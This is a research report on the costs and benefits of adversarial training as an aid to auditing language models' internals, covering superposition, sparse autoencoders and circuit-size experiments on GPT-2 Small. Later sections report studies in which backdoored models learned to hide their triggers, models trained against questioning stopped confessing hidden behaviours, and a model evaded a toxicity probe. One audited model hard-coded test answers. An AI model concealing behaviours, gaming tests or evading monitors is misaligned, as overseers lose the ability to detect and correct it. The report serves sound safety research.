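# The cost of adversarial training as a way to make frontier AI models easier to interpret

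## What is adversarial training, and why might it help someone inspect a model?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that a program has altered to make the network fail. Developers normally use it to prevent attackers from changing what a model does by slightly altering an image or a prompt. As a side effect, some networks trained this way are easier for a person to interpret, which has led to a proposal to use the method as an aid to auditing. Auditors examine a model, including its internals, for unsafe behaviour or hidden objectives. Whether the proposal makes sense for the largest models depends on what the training costs and how much it helps auditors.

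### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon.

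They explain the large effect of such a small change mostly with arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift ε can be too small to see, but n may be in the hundreds of thousands for a photograph, so the total is large.

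The largest change that the attack may make is the perturbation budget, also written ε (epsilon). Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns, within that budget, and trains the model on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

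The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an input x with correct label y, the inner maximum is the largest loss L that any change δ in the permitted set S can cause, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. Training chooses the model's weights θ to make the average of this worst-case loss over the data as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same problem without the inner maximum.

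### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and stays within the budget. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. One training step goes like this:

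1. Start at random. The program adds a random change to the image, within the budget. A pixel of brightness 100 may land anywhere from 92 to 108; say it lands on 105.
2. Take a gradient step. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by 2 in that direction. The pixel goes from 105 to 107.
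3. Project back. Another step would take the pixel to 109, outside the budget, so the program returns it to 108.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for seven gradient steps in all.
5. Update the weights. The program computes the loss on the altered image, with its original correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, just as in ordinary training.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

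where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attack starts afresh on the next batch, because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer work.

Adversarial training has to be adapted for text because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened. But the model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, and a program can shift those numbers. This is called an embedding-space attack. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, against a ten-step attack of this kind. The limit on the shift ranged from 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's vector, and the training loss combined ordinary and attacked text.

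Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is reported with it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all at the same budget.

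### What an auditor looks at

Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so it can miss a model that misbehaves only on other inputs, even though the mechanism for the misbehaviour is already in its weights. Researchers can plant such misbehaviour deliberately. Filan (2023) interviewed the researcher Stephen Casper about a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden inside neural networks. Auditors have a few kinds of tool for finding problems like this.

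The oldest is the saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks the parts with the most influence on the model's output or loss. In its simplest form, it is the gradient from step 2 above, drawn as a picture. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and the map highlights the snow, the auditor learns that the snow may have influenced the label. But saliency maps can mislead. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) points out that some popular methods produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the image, and that these pictures are unrelated to the network's decision.

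A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Elimadi trained SAEs on a point in GPT-2 Small where 768 numbers represent each token. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which about 32 were active on an average token. An auditor can collect the passages that activate a given feature, form a hypothesis about what it represents, and then watch for it elsewhere. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and an auditor who relies on it can't see what it leaves out.

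Features alone do not explain how the model gets from its input to its answer. For that an auditor wants a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces one of its behaviours. Take a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", which a competent model completes with "Anna". GPT-2 Small, in Elimadi's analysis, is a graph of 156 components and 32,491 connections. The question is how few of those connections suffice to prefer "Anna" to "Tom". Faithfulness measures how well a candidate circuit does:

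$$F = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. "Clean" means running the whole model on the real sentence, and "corrupt" means running it on a version with the names swapped. When the circuit is tested, its connections carry values from the real sentence and the rest carry values from the swapped one. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the full behaviour, and 0 means that it recovers none. If two circuits are equally faithful, the smaller one has fewer connections for a person to inspect.

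### Superposition

Many neurons represent more than one thing, which makes a model much harder to inspect. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, causing interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies this in networks small enough to understand completely.

Suppose a layer has two numbers to record three features of a text: that it is in French, that it mentions a price, and that it contains a date. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. If the features are equally important and rarely occur together, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activation points along that feature's arrow. A French text with no price and no date scores 1 on the French arrow and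 −½ on each of the other two. These unwanted scores are called interference. Setting negative scores to zero removes them, so the network can store a third feature with little loss of accuracy.

The scores become inaccurate when features occur together. For example, a French text that mentions a price scores only ½ on each of those arrows, when it should score 1. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, each feature has two thirds of a dimension, and neither of the layer's two numbers has a single meaning on its own.

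An attacker can use this by adding 0.2 of the price feature and 0.2 of the date feature to the French text. The French score falls from 1 to 0.8, while the other two scores stay below zero and are set to zero. Real layers may hold thousands of overlapping features, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how many negligible changes like these add up at one layer and then carry over into the next.

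Their account also suggests why adversarial training might help an auditor. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average, and rare collisions barely affect that average. An attacker causes those collisions, so training against one penalises worst-case interference, and the easiest way to reduce it may be to store fewer features with less overlap. Gorton and Lewis offer this as an intuition, not a derivation, though they did find less superposition in toy models after adversarial training. In larger networks, adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity.

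### Where the proposal came from

The first hint that adversarial training might make a model easier to inspect came in 2014, when the method was still new. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier had become "significantly more localized and interpretable", but they did not explore this further.

Four years later, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the observation that caught on. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they drew the loss gradients of image classifiers as pictures, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other parts of the image that a person would pick out. The researchers' explanation was that a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that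 people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network has to rely on ones that are harder to reverse, which tend to be the ones people use too.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied internal representations rather than gradients in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. With an ordinary network, they could easily construct two images that looked nothing alike but had nearly the same activations in the second-to-last layer. This mostly failed with a robust network, because an image altered to match a target's activations usually ended up resembling the target. They could also alter an image to increase a single component of the robust network's representation, which produced a recognisable picture of what that component responded to.

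This evidence is suggestive, but it is about pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, noted that the case that robust networks are human-like rested mostly on visualisations.

In 2023, Casper, a PhD student at MIT, turned the observation into an argument about safety in a series of blog posts for engineers. In *EIS II* he holds that interpretability tools are interchangeable with any other technique for describing, evaluating or debugging a system. On that view, adversarial training serves the same purpose as an interpretability tool if it produces a network that people can describe better, even though it is not a method for looking at networks. He also argues that if ordinary networks rely on useful features that people cannot recognise, better tools will only show the auditor those features more clearly, and it may be wiser to train a different network.

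The argument depends on that "if". Casper's evidence for such features came from image classifiers, and he limited his claim accordingly. He also noted that Engstrom and colleagues had not put their more legible networks to any engineering use. The image results cannot establish whether the same kind of feature makes a large language model hard to audit.

### Security, auditing and the bill

A developer who trains a model for security should match the perturbation budget to what the expected attacker can do. The training succeeds if the model has high robust accuracy against the strongest known attack, and legible internals are a bonus. When the purpose is auditing, the developer may face no attacker, and the training succeeds if auditors find more or find it faster. Robustness is only a means to that.

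A budget that suits security may not suit interpretability. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients looked most meaningful at intermediate robustness, and less so in excessively robust models. A cheap form of training that fails against a determined attacker might still make a model's internals easier to interpret. A developer who already trains adversarially for security gets any gain in interpretability at no extra cost, whereas one who does it mainly for auditing has to justify the entire cost by its value for auditing.

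Adversarially trained models tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggested a possible reason: if robustness requires giving up superposition, the model represents fewer features. Adversarial training also takes more compute, because each step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network before the weights change.

The last part is the engineering work of choosing the attack and the budget, keeping the training stable, and checking that the robustness is real. Elimadi compared each model's loss under a one-step attack and under the ten-step attack, since a wide gap suggests that the model resists only weak attacks. Two of the six adversarially trained models failed this check.

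Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training to remove superposition from their toy models. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. They did not pursue the idea, citing the added cost and complexity, and turned to other approaches first.

Their models were tiny, whereas this report is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time. GPT-2 Small, which Elimadi used, is also orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier model. Elimadi took the finished model and continued training it adversarially on one billion tokens of text, rather than training it adversarially from scratch. Any figure for a frontier model based on these experiments is an extrapolation from small models.

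## How much easier to interpret do adversarially trained models become?

The best evidence on a language model comes from Elimadi's experiment on GPT-2 Small, and it is mixed. After adversarial training, an SAE reconstructed the model's activations slightly better, about a quarter fewer features were active on the test task, and a nearly complete circuit for that task needed far fewer connections. But a less complete circuit was no smaller than before, and the model got noticeably worse at a second task. The older evidence comes from toy models and image classifiers, which are less like the language models an auditor would examine.

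### Images and toy models

Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary and robust image classifiers, and other researchers later repeated the comparison with more elaborate saliency maps, called attributions. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, trained the 18-layer network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The robust network's attributions were smoother, and its learned features looked more like real objects. Such findings help an auditor see which parts of an input matter, but Elimadi points out that they do not measure the mechanism that turns the input into an answer.

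Gorton and Lewis looked inside the network, starting with toy models in which they knew every feature. Each model receives 100 features, squeezes them into 20 numbers, and tries to recover all 100:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a learned offset. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The column's length is close to 1 if the model stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the features per dimension. A model that stores 60 of the 100 features has 3 per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

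The offset usually keeps this crowding from causing errors. Suppose 50 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Two of them at full strength add 0.2 to the target's score, and an offset of −0.2 cancels that. Most features are absent from most inputs, so the offset is nearly always enough. But an attacker who adds all 50 features at a strength of 0.05 each raises the score by 0.25, which exceeds the offset, and the model registers a feature that isn't there.

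Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each one with a single-step change a tenth as large as the average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. They then trained new models on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs, and these stored fewer features per dimension than the original models did at the same feature rarity. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the robust one had about half as much interference on average as the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that robust toy models drop the features that an attack most easily disrupts, but left open whether less superposition makes real models easier to interpret.

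Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure for their next test. They trained SAEs at four depths in ResNet18s that other researchers had trained against attacks of several sizes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the same number of active features, the SAEs had lower error on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, since an SAE can reconstruct a network's activations more accurately when there are fewer features and they overlap less. They could think of no other change that would have the same effect.

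SAE error could fall without the features becoming less entangled, because activations that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to compress, however many features they contain. Elimadi measured something like this in GPT-2 Small, where the variation fell off more steeply after the leading directions as adversarial training got stronger. A lower SAE error is therefore good evidence that the activations have become simpler, but weaker evidence that their features have become less entangled.

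The claim that attacks exploit interference has firmer support. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small classifiers with fewer internal dimensions than classes, which forces the directions for different classes to overlap. They then worked out the most effective way to make the network mistake class j for class k:

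$$\delta \propto W_e^{T}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here w_j and w_k are the internal directions that count as evidence for classes j and k, and W_e maps the input into the internal dimensions. Each part of the input changes in proportion to how far it pushes the internal state from j towards k, even if it is unrelated to either class. PGD uses only the gradient, but it produced almost the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers gave the network as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

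Larger image classifiers followed the same pattern less closely. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted such side effects well when the network had to represent its ten classes in two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. They left the effect of adversarial training to future work. If a network is vulnerable for some other reason, adversarial training could fix that weakness without removing the superposition that makes the network hard for an auditor to interpret.

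### When adversarial training adds features

The toy models suggest a simple rule: robust networks have fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues tested that rule on small image classifiers, and it failed. They trained an SAE on each layer and computed every feature's share p of the total activation. From these shares they calculated the number of effective features:

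$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2, because the layer mostly represents one feature. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. The absolute figures depend on how the SAE is set up, so the researchers recommend using them only for comparisons.

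On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it cut the number by as much as 60%. Networks with only 8 hidden units lost features on every task, whereas those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those already full have to prune. Some of their results don't fully fit this explanation, including cases in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

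This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet18s had to distinguish the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they probably had much less spare capacity than a similar-sized network sorting photographs into ten classes. The two teams also measured different things, and SAE error can fall even if the number of effective features rises.

But if robust networks were easier to interpret only because they had fewer features, the benefit should disappear in networks that gain features. Bereska and colleagues mention, but did not test, the possibility that adversarial training may instead replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features that are closer to human concepts. In that case, an auditor would have more features to go through but understand more of them.

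It is hard to guess how adversarial training would affect a frontier model, because on this account the effect depends on the model's capacity relative to the demands of its task. A frontier model has enormous capacity, but predicting every kind of text is also enormously demanding. Bereska and colleagues speculate that very large models might escape capacity constraints entirely. If so, adversarial training could increase the number of features an auditor has to deal with.

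### GPT-2 Small

Elimadi studied this question in a language model and also measured circuit size, which the image studies did not. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion extra tokens in the same order, six against the ten-step embedding-space attack and one in the ordinary way. The ordinarily trained copy made it possible to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the extra text. The other six covered each combination of three perturbation budgets and two loss weightings, in which attacked text made up 20% or 50% of the training loss.

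All seven copies stayed at least 99.4% accurate on the names task, in which the model must choose "Anna" over "Tom". The comparison is mostly between the ordinary copy and the most robust one, which had the largest budget and the heavier weighting. The attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) and the robust copy's by 0.36. An earlier plan to train both kinds of model from scratch didn't work because the standard model didn't learn the names task and a one-step adversarial run failed.

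The SAE's reconstruction error was 1.160 for the ordinary model and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. Elimadi trained three SAEs on each model, and the two sets of results did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in SAE training. The difference is small, though it looks larger on activations rescaled to a common length, where the SAE's final training loss was about 12% lower for the robust model. The error did not fall steadily as the models became more robust. A copy with the lighter weighting had the lowest error, rather than the most robust copy.

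The number of active features fell more, and more consistently. On the names and the final words of the test sentences, 1,612 features were active in the ordinary model and 1,196, or 26% fewer, in the robust one. Across the seven copies, each increase in measured robustness came with a lower count.

An auditor would read only the most influential of these features, though. Elimadi ranked the features by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right name. Covering 90% of the total effect took 343 features in the ordinary model and 276 in the robust one, so an auditor who wanted a thorough account would have about a fifth fewer features to read in the robust model. Covering half of the effect took 48 and 43, so an auditor who wanted only the main features would have about a tenth fewer.

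The robust model had fewer active features, but the task did not depend on a smaller proportion of them. There is also little evidence that the individual features were more specialised. Elimadi removed the 100 most important features one at a time and measured how much the model's wider predictions changed, reasoning that removing a specialised feature should have few side effects. The side effects tended to be smaller in the robust model, but they were larger in one of the three SAE comparisons on the names task. None of these measurements involved a person trying to work out what a feature means.

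### How large a circuit does an auditor need?

To find out how much of the model it takes to perform the names task, Elimadi searched for circuits, using 200 sentences:

1. Run the model on a real sentence and on the same sentence with the names swapped, and record the values that its connections carry in each case.
2. Estimate how much the preference for the right name would change if a connection carried its "swapped" value. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two values by a gradient, averaged over several points between the real sentence and the swapped one.
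3. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects as a candidate circuit and calculate its faithfulness.
4. Repeat with more connections, in steps that roughly double, and note the first size that reaches the required faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
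| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

About 1,000 connections recover 85% of either model's behaviour. In the ordinary model, 2,000 connections recover only 89%, 4,000 recover 90%, and 8,000 recover 91%. Recovery passes 95% only at 16,000 connections, which is half the graph and hardly a simplification. In the robust model, 2,000 connections recover 97%. The ordinary model may need more because the last tenth of its behaviour comes from a very large number of weak connections, of the kind that interference would produce, but Elimadi did not test this.

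The ratios are less reliable than they look in the table. Because the sizes tested roughly double each time, a circuit recorded as needing 4,000 connections could need as few as 2,001, and the ordinary model missed the 90% mark at 2,000 by only one point. The robust model's faithfulness also fluctuates, falling from 97% with 2,000 connections to 92% with 4,000, and it stays above 95% only from 8,000 onwards. If an auditor required the score to stay above 95% as the circuit grew, the robust model's advantage would be twofold instead of eightfold. Under the same requirement at 90%, the advantage would still be fourfold.

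The direction of the result held up in other runs. The four adversarially trained copies that passed Elimadi's robustness check each needed at most 2,000 connections at both 90% and 95%. Elimadi also trained one ordinary and one robust copy on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The ordinary copy needed 4,000 connections at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the robust copy needed 1,000 and 2,000. But the four robust copies were all compared with the same ordinary copy. Elimadi did not retrain that copy or repeat the circuit search on other sentences, so nobody knows how much the circuit sizes vary by chance.

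At 70%, the ordinary model has the smaller subgraph instead. Elimadi doesn't count a subgraph below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces too little of the behaviour. Still, an auditor who only wanted a rough explanation would find one more easily in the ordinary model.

How much adversarial training helps therefore depends on the auditor's goal. For a general idea of how the model picks a name, 85% faithfulness may well be enough, and adversarial training then makes the auditor's job no easier. The robust model has the advantage when the auditor wants to rule out further mechanisms and so can't ignore the missing 15%. But even 1,000 connections are too many to examine by hand. Because the score covers only the names task, even a highly faithful circuit gives no assurance about what the model does with other text.

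### Simpler, or just weaker?

Elimadi also tested the models on the Greater-Than task. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to 32 and earlier. It was 0.671 for the ordinary model and 0.442 for the robust one, a fall of about a third. Across the six adversarially trained copies, the score fell almost steadily as robustness increased, even though accuracy on the names task hardly changed.

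The robust model also looked simpler on Greater-Than by Elimadi's measures. It had 36% fewer active features, and its circuit needed 2,000 connections at 95% faithfulness, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary model. But it was also worse at the task, and a weaker behaviour may need a smaller circuit. Elimadi therefore doesn't count Greater-Than as evidence that adversarial training makes circuits smaller.

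The same worry applies, more mildly, to the names task. The models are matched on accuracy, which measures whether a model prefers the right name but not how strongly. Every copy scores above 99%, so a somewhat weaker preference would not show up. This matters because a developer could make any model easier to inspect by making it less capable. An auditor needs to compare two models that do the same things equally well, and so far that comparison exists for only one task, on one small model, with one type of attack.

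*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a larger model, though on a different question. The model was Llama 2 7B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The researchers took pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the model's activations on one from its activations on the other, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. If most of it does, the model represents the distinction behind its refusals compactly, which should make the distinction easier to find.

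In the ordinary chat model, the top two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation. After embedding-space adversarial training, they accounted for about 49%, so the representation became slightly less compact, if it changed at all. When Abbas and colleagues instead attacked the activations at the model's fourth layer during training, the figure rose to about 74%, so where the attack is applied may matter a good deal. These results cover one behaviour in one model, and a compact representation isn't necessarily understandable to a person. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that Elimadi's kind of training will simplify whatever an auditor cares about.

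### Would better scores help an auditor?

A lower SAE error helps an auditor only if it leads to better findings, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Elimadi cites *SAEBench* (2025), in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction and sparsity scores did not reliably do better on practical interpretability tasks. Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can also learn substantially different features, so an auditor's list of features depends partly on chance.

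The scores themselves are hard to check because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, avoided this problem by using a synthetic model built from about 16,000 known features. Chanin trained a range of SAEs on it and checked whether each benchmark score tracked how well the SAE had recovered those features. Several scores were noisy or poor at telling good SAEs from bad ones. The most reliable was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a known property of a text. This version used 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Elimadi's comparison did not include a test of this kind.

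In Elimadi's results, all six adversarially trained copies had a lower SAE error and fewer active features than the ordinary model. But at 85% faithfulness, the circuits of five copies needed exactly as many connections as the ordinary model's, and the sixth needed more. An auditor who relied on the SAE scores would have wrongly expected smaller circuits in all six.

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see how often an auditor finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests. The auditor was an AI agent, which questioned the model and then submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. Adding an SAE made little difference for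 any type of model. The most helpful addition, a tool that wrote many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%.

SAEs did help in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 attempts without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. But two tools that only prompt the model found the same bias in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE surfaced closely related features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A cleaner SAE would not have fixed that, since the agent already had the useful feature.

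Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools, and the results might already differ with a skilled human auditor. Their study also did not involve models trained to resist perturbations, so it can't show whether such training would make the SAE more useful. An experiment could test this by planting the same behaviours in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, checking that both still perform equally well, and comparing how often auditors succeed. None of the comparisons of robust and ordinary models described above includes such a test.

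### Could adversarial training hide what auditors are looking for?

Adversarial training could also make models harder to audit. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to show harmful behaviours only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. These behaviours could survive standard safety training, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which helped them hide the behaviours without losing them. A developer who tested such a model could easily conclude that it was safe.

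That experiment used a different kind of adversarial training from Elimadi's. It was meant to remove unsafe behaviour. Trainers looked for prompts that brought out the behaviour and trained the model to respond acceptably to them. If none of those prompts contains the real trigger, the training can narrow the range of inputs that set off the behaviour instead of removing it. Elimadi's training only required the model to predict the same next token after an attack had shifted the input slightly. It did not target any particular behaviour, so it is less likely to teach the model to conceal anything.

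It could still have a similar side effect. An attack on an ordinary prompt may happen to shift it towards the trigger, and the training then penalises the model if the hidden behaviour starts to appear. But the exact trigger may never occur in the training text, and the behaviour would then stay in the weights. The model would have a narrower trigger that is harder to find by trying similar prompts. An auditor would then depend more on examining the model's internals, and it is unknown whether the training would have made that easier.

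*AuditBench* is a later and larger test of concealment, again with training on prompts. Many of the models confessed to their hidden behaviours when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them on attempts to extract a confession. The milder method used only examples of acceptable replies, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Both methods reduced confessions but left the hidden behaviours in place.

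The training also changed how much the agent gained from tools that read or alter a model's internals. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder training. After the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. So training a model to withstand questioning can also make these tools less useful, even when the training doesn't target them.

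Concealment isn't inevitable, however. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training a one-billion-parameter model directly against a probe, a simple classifier that detects toxicity from the model's activations. The model learned to evade the probe under supervised fine-tuning, though a retrained probe could still detect toxicity. When the model was instead trained on preferences between better and worse responses, the original kind of probe kept working.

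The researchers could not tell whether the second model had stopped representing toxic responses or had only stopped producing them. Toxicity, unlike deception, is also easy to spot in a model's output. The choice of training method does not give a general rule either, because in *AuditBench* the method that learned from both good and bad examples concealed more than supervised fine-tuning did. A developer using adversarial training to aid auditing could not assume that it was harmless in this respect, and would be prudent to plant a known behaviour before training and check that auditors can still find it afterwards.

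## How much ordinary performance is lost, and why?

GPT-2 Small's weaker performance on the Greater-Than task fits a pattern first seen in image classifiers. Adversarial training usually makes a network worse on ordinary inputs, by several percentage points on standard image benchmarks and by much more on some specialised ones. The reason for the loss matters to an auditor as much as its size, because an adversarially trained network might be easier to interpret simply because it has learned less.

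### One strong clue and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues used an invented task to show why we should expect a loss. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and a list of numbers correlated with it. The first number matches the label 95% of the time. The other d numbers are weak features, each with a mean of 3/√d in the direction of the label and a variance of 1. If d is 10,000, the mean is only 0.03, so the sign of any one weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time.

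Averaging the weak features gives a much better clue. The mean of the average is still 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, or 0.01. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations off:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr\left[\mathcal{N}\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{d}}, \tfrac{1}{d}\right) > 0\right] \approx 99.9\%$$

Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 6/√d, which is 0.06 here. That is twice the mean of a weak feature, so the attacker can move every mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then points to the wrong label, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same attack is too small to reverse the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one, so its accuracy is 95% with or without an attack, almost five points lower than averaging the weak features achieves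 without one.

No classifier can avoid this. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03 could be an ordinary input with the label −1 whose strong feature is wrong, or an attacked input with the label +1. The two look identical, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. That limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 76% for one with 96%.

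More data would not remove the limit, because it holds even for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. In the researchers' experiments on real images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, mostly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full datasets. Frontier models are trained on enormous amounts of data, so the full-dataset result is probably more relevant to them, though the experiments used only small image classifiers.

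In the invented task, the robust classifier uses one number, whereas the ordinary classifier adds up 10,000, none of which matters much on its own. Relying on one number makes the robust classifier far easier to explain but also less accurate.

### Does a more legible network have to know less?

Elimadi found something similar in toy models like those of Gorton and Lewis. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. When each feature was present in 10% or 12% of inputs, ordinary training kept all 100. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four feature frequencies that Elimadi tried.

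The design made this result likely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length. When features are present 10% of the time, that is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. The 70 weak features together also made up only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so a model whose loss is the squared error can lose most of its features with almost no change in its average loss.

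Which features survive depends on more than their strength. In another experiment, all 100 features were equally strong and equally common, and the adversarially trained models still dropped more of them than the ordinary models did. The dropped features were as useful as the ones that survived, but they tended to interfere more with the others, which made them harder to store.

In these models, then, superposition and performance both fall largely because the model represents fewer features. But dropping features may not be the only way to become robust. Gorton and Lewis noticed that their robust toy models often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. They conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others. If so, a network could gain some robustness by rearranging its features without losing any, which would leave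 an auditor with just as many features to read.

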